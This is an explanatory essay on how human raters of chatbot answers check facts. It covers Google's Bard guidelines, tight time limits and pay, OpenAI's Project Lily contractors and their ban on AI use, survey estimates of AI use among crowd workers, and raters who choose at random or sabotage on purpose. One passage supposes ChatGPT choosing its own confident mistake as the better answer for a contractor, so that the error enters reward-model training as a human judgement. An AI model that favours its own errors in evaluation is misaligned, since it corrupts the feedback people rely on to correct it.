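As quoted, neither the old rule nor the new one mentions searching. Expertise is different from checking, since a doctor can rely on an outdated memory of a standard dose that a teacher could look up. The old rule probably helped mainly by giving raters subjects in which they could spot errors without searching. That raises $g$ in the detection-rate formula, the chance of catching an error without searching, and the new rule lowers it. The new rule could lead to more searching if raters try to learn about unfamiliar subjects, but writing "not my field" is much quicker.

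### "Current knowledge or quick web search"

An earlier set of Google instructions does mention searching. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on leaked documents and interviews with six contractors who rated Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. The instructions told raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, judging from "your current knowledge or quick web search". Raters did not have to do "a rigorous fact check" when they assessed helpfulness.

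The first of those phrases lets a rater choose between an open search and a plausibility judgement. A rater who is certain that coughing stops a heart attack can therefore approve the myth while following the instructions. Google had told LaMDA's groundedness raters to verify every factual claim, but those raters scored factual support, while the Bard rules covered helpfulness.

The instructions also described one answer's factual error as minor in context. The answer, to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. This is sensible, because few people who ask that question need the date of one film. But the example also gives raters little reason to look up such details, even though they can't always know before a search whether it will reveal a trivial error or a serious one.

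Other Bard tasks were closer to fact-checking, and workers often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. One example in the instructions described evidence that a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The anonymous contractors said they judged answers about medication doses and state laws without expertise in those subjects.

Google responded that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. That could explain some of their complaints, but it doesn't fully answer them, since even the helpfulness guidelines included an instruction to look out for inaccurate information.

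### What fits into three minutes

The documents that Alba saw set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The AI answers in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* contained about 11 claims each. For an answer of that length, a three-minute deadline leaves about 16 seconds per claim, or about 11 seconds if reading the answer and filling in the form take one minute.

Min's raters needed 17–28 seconds per claim even with Wikipedia in front of them. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, searching took 85 seconds per statement. At that rate, a Bard rater could check one of the 11 claims within a three-minute deadline, or two within five minutes.

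The shortest deadline was three minutes, and other tasks allowed more time. Given that limit, the instruction about a "quick web search" can't have meant a search for every claim, at least on the quickest tasks.

A later study, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, suggests that tight limits continued. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The table combines their accounts with Alba's.

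| Work | Time per task | Hourly pay | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Bard's answers for Google, 2023 | As little as 3 minutes | As little as $14 | Leaked documents for the time, anonymous accounts for the pay |
| Fact-checking for Google through Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, 2025 | 5 minutes | Not given | Anonymous account |
| Reviewing videos at the outsourcing firm Telus, 2025 | 5 minutes | $12–14 | Anonymous account for the time, named worker for the pay |
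| Grading essay-length work for the rating platform Outlier, 2025 | About 5 minutes | Not given | Anonymous account |

The Digitive worker gives the most direct account of checking in commercial rating, and reported doing "fact-checking all day" while the firm closely monitored the time spent on each task. So some of Google's raters check facts as their main job. The account doesn't include how many claims each task contained, or whether the worker searched for evidence or read a source supplied with the task.

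The Telus worker said that time beyond the limit was unpaid. Someone who took ten minutes over a video would be paid for five. At $14 an hour, that person would effectively earn $7 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The example concerns videos, but under a similar rule for AI answers, any searching raters did after the time ran out would be unpaid.

Among the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of these felt that it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time, and 33% did so every week. These are presumably the tasks with the most to read and check. Such answers either go to raters who work faster or are not rated at all.

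These percentages may be too high. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and the union has an interest in showing poor conditions. The respondents worked for 28 firms and included content moderators and writers as well as raters, so we can't tell from the survey what share of Google's raters had too little time.

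Workers and Google also disagree about enforcement. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the outsourcing firm Appen who spoke to Alba under his own name, said an AI system flagged workers who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not comment.

Quality checks don't necessarily reward a rater for looking things up. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm expected 97% accuracy, based on guidance that didn't cover the range of answers workers had to rate. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer with no business expertise. Managers suggested doing more good work to raise the average instead of appealing. Like a bonus for agreement, such a system can penalize a rater for being right.

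### OpenAI's rules

The most recent evidence about OpenAI is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media based on internal documents. It reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate its answers. For each prompt, they summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. One guide describes an excellent answer as giving "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style.

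None of these steps, as Cox describes them, includes a search. The full guides may well cover facts in more detail, but asking raters for accuracy alone does little to prompt them to check. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT's raters also lacked a search step.

Real conversations are also harder for raters to check because they can contain personal information, which OpenAI's privacy filter sometimes misses. A rater who pastes those details into a search engine would share them with another company. Many claims about a user's own life also have no public evidence. If ChatGPT tells someone that their landlord broke the terms of their lease, a rater can look up the relevant law but can't look up what the lease says.

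OpenAI's contractors also work under a strict ban on using AI. In a second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to one document. Another document bans reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI to review work or write feedback, and the ban extends to Grammarly and automatic translation. Mercor said in a statement that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

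Two of the three anonymous contractors who described OpenAI's projects said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of them said colleagues used it "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. A contractor who admitted to using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts show that the ban has consequences, but we can't use workers' impressions to calculate how often people break it.

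The parts of the ban that Cox quotes don't forbid ordinary searching. But search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, so a rater who types "lisinopril usual starting dose" into Google may read one before reaching any web page. Cox doesn't report whether reading the summary would break the rules.

Reviewers look for very fast work, repetitive words, and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions to the contractor. The word and punctuation signs apply only to writing, so they won't appear if a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better, clicks on that answer and writes the critique themselves.

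Very fast work could come from a contractor who uses AI, chooses at random, or honestly judges answers by how plausible they sound. None of these contractors has looked for evidence, so speed is a reasonable warning sign of poor checking. It is weaker evidence of AI use, and contractors who know that speed is checked can wait before submitting.

Pay for this work can be much higher than for Google's raters. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 an hour on some Project Lily assignments but doesn't name a source. Median pay in the 2025 survey of data workers was $15 an hour.

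Higher hourly pay makes each search more expensive for the company without giving the rater more time per answer. Three minutes on one claim costs $0.75 at $15 an hour and $2.50 at $50, so an answer with 11 claims costs $8.25 or $27.50 per rater. The higher cost gives a company a reason to shorten the time. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an anonymous communications expert working for an unnamed leading AI lab says the client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she started, and that contractors received no pay for assignments that ran over.

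### Asking one chatbot about another

A contractor who asks a chatbot whether an answer is correct may miss its errors, because chatbots are trained on much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. The contractor may still feel that they have checked the answer, since they consulted something other than their own memory and a good chatbot is right most of the time.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 100 are false. A rater asks a chatbot about each one, and the chatbot misjudges 100 of the 1,000. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it will accept about ten of the false claims, and the rater will catch the other 90. But if the two systems learned from the same mistaken pages, the chatbot might accept 70 of the false claims, and the rater would catch only 30. The chatbot is 90% accurate in both cases, so the rater can't tell from its overall accuracy how useful it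 is for checking the model's claims.

The overlap could be even larger if the rater asks the model that wrote the answer, as an OpenAI contractor who uses ChatGPT may do. If ChatGPT picks its own confident mistake as the better answer and the contractor records that choice, the reward model is trained on it as a human judgement. Collecting more ratings won't help if other contractors ask the same chatbot.

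When annotators copy their ratings from an AI, they also make companies' tests of AI judges unreliable, because a judge's ratings will match any label copied from it.

A chatbot that searches the web is more useful than one that doesn't, as Badshah and colleagues found with AI judges. A rater who opens a link from the chatbot has checked a source, although the chatbot chose it. If the rater reads only the verdict, the chatbot may make the rating worse, as wrong AI verdicts did in Google DeepMind's experiment.

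An argument for letting raters use AI is that a hurried contractor who copies a good AI verdict could be right more often than one who guesses. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, AI agents with checking tools did better than people. But OpenAI can ask the chatbot itself without paying someone $50 an hour, so human raters are worth paying to catch the errors that the AI misses.

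### How common AI use is

Estimates of AI use come mainly from crowd workers doing other tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues put it at 33–46% among Mechanical Turk workers summarising medical abstracts in 2023. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the test with 168 Prolific workers that July and found a rate of about one in three. The estimates relied on a program that classifies text as AI-written or not. Its results matched the workers' behaviour fairly well, since it labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when workers had copied text and only 9% when they hadn't.

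*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gives a newer estimate of AI use, from a survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use when someone copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using AI.

On this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific used AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have controlled many of the accounts. The lower figure for Prolific doesn't prove that AI use there has fallen since 2023, because people are more tempted to use AI to summarise a scientific abstract, as in the 2023 task, than to give an opinion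 about drones.

Xu and Malkin also tested asking participants not to use AI. They suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants who received the request and four of the 50 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they suspected less AI use, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

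Their results raise doubts about OpenAI's use of speed as a warning sign. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other participants. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that AI users finish faster. They may have lost time moving text back and forth.

The survey also included a simple multiple-choice reading question. Three commercial chatbots all got it right, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI to write text but answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. A contractor who has to choose an answer and write a critique could do the same, using a chatbot for the critique but carelessly making the choice, which is what trains the reward model.

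### Random choices and deliberate sabotage

A fourth anonymous contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random, without paying attention, or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Cox doesn't link the behaviour to OpenAI in particular.

The contractor is partly right about the effect. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and 80% of conscientious raters choose the better one.

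| The other 10 raters | Votes for the better answer when 80% of the 90 conscientious raters choose it | Votes for the better answer when 55% of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 77 | 54.5 |
| Always pick the worse answer | 72 | 49.5 |

Ten saboteurs are enough to reverse the result when the choice is close, but the better answer still wins by a wide margin when the choice is easy. One person's influence also depends on how many ratings they supply. In some projects, a handful of people have supplied most of the data.

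But this contractor may not want to do the work needed to always pick the worse answer. A rude or rambling answer is easy to spot, but if one answer dates the Harrow Point ferry service to 1911 and another to 1931, a saboteur has to look up the date to know which is wrong. A saboteur who judges only by how the answers sound would reject the more polished one, even when it contains the mistake.
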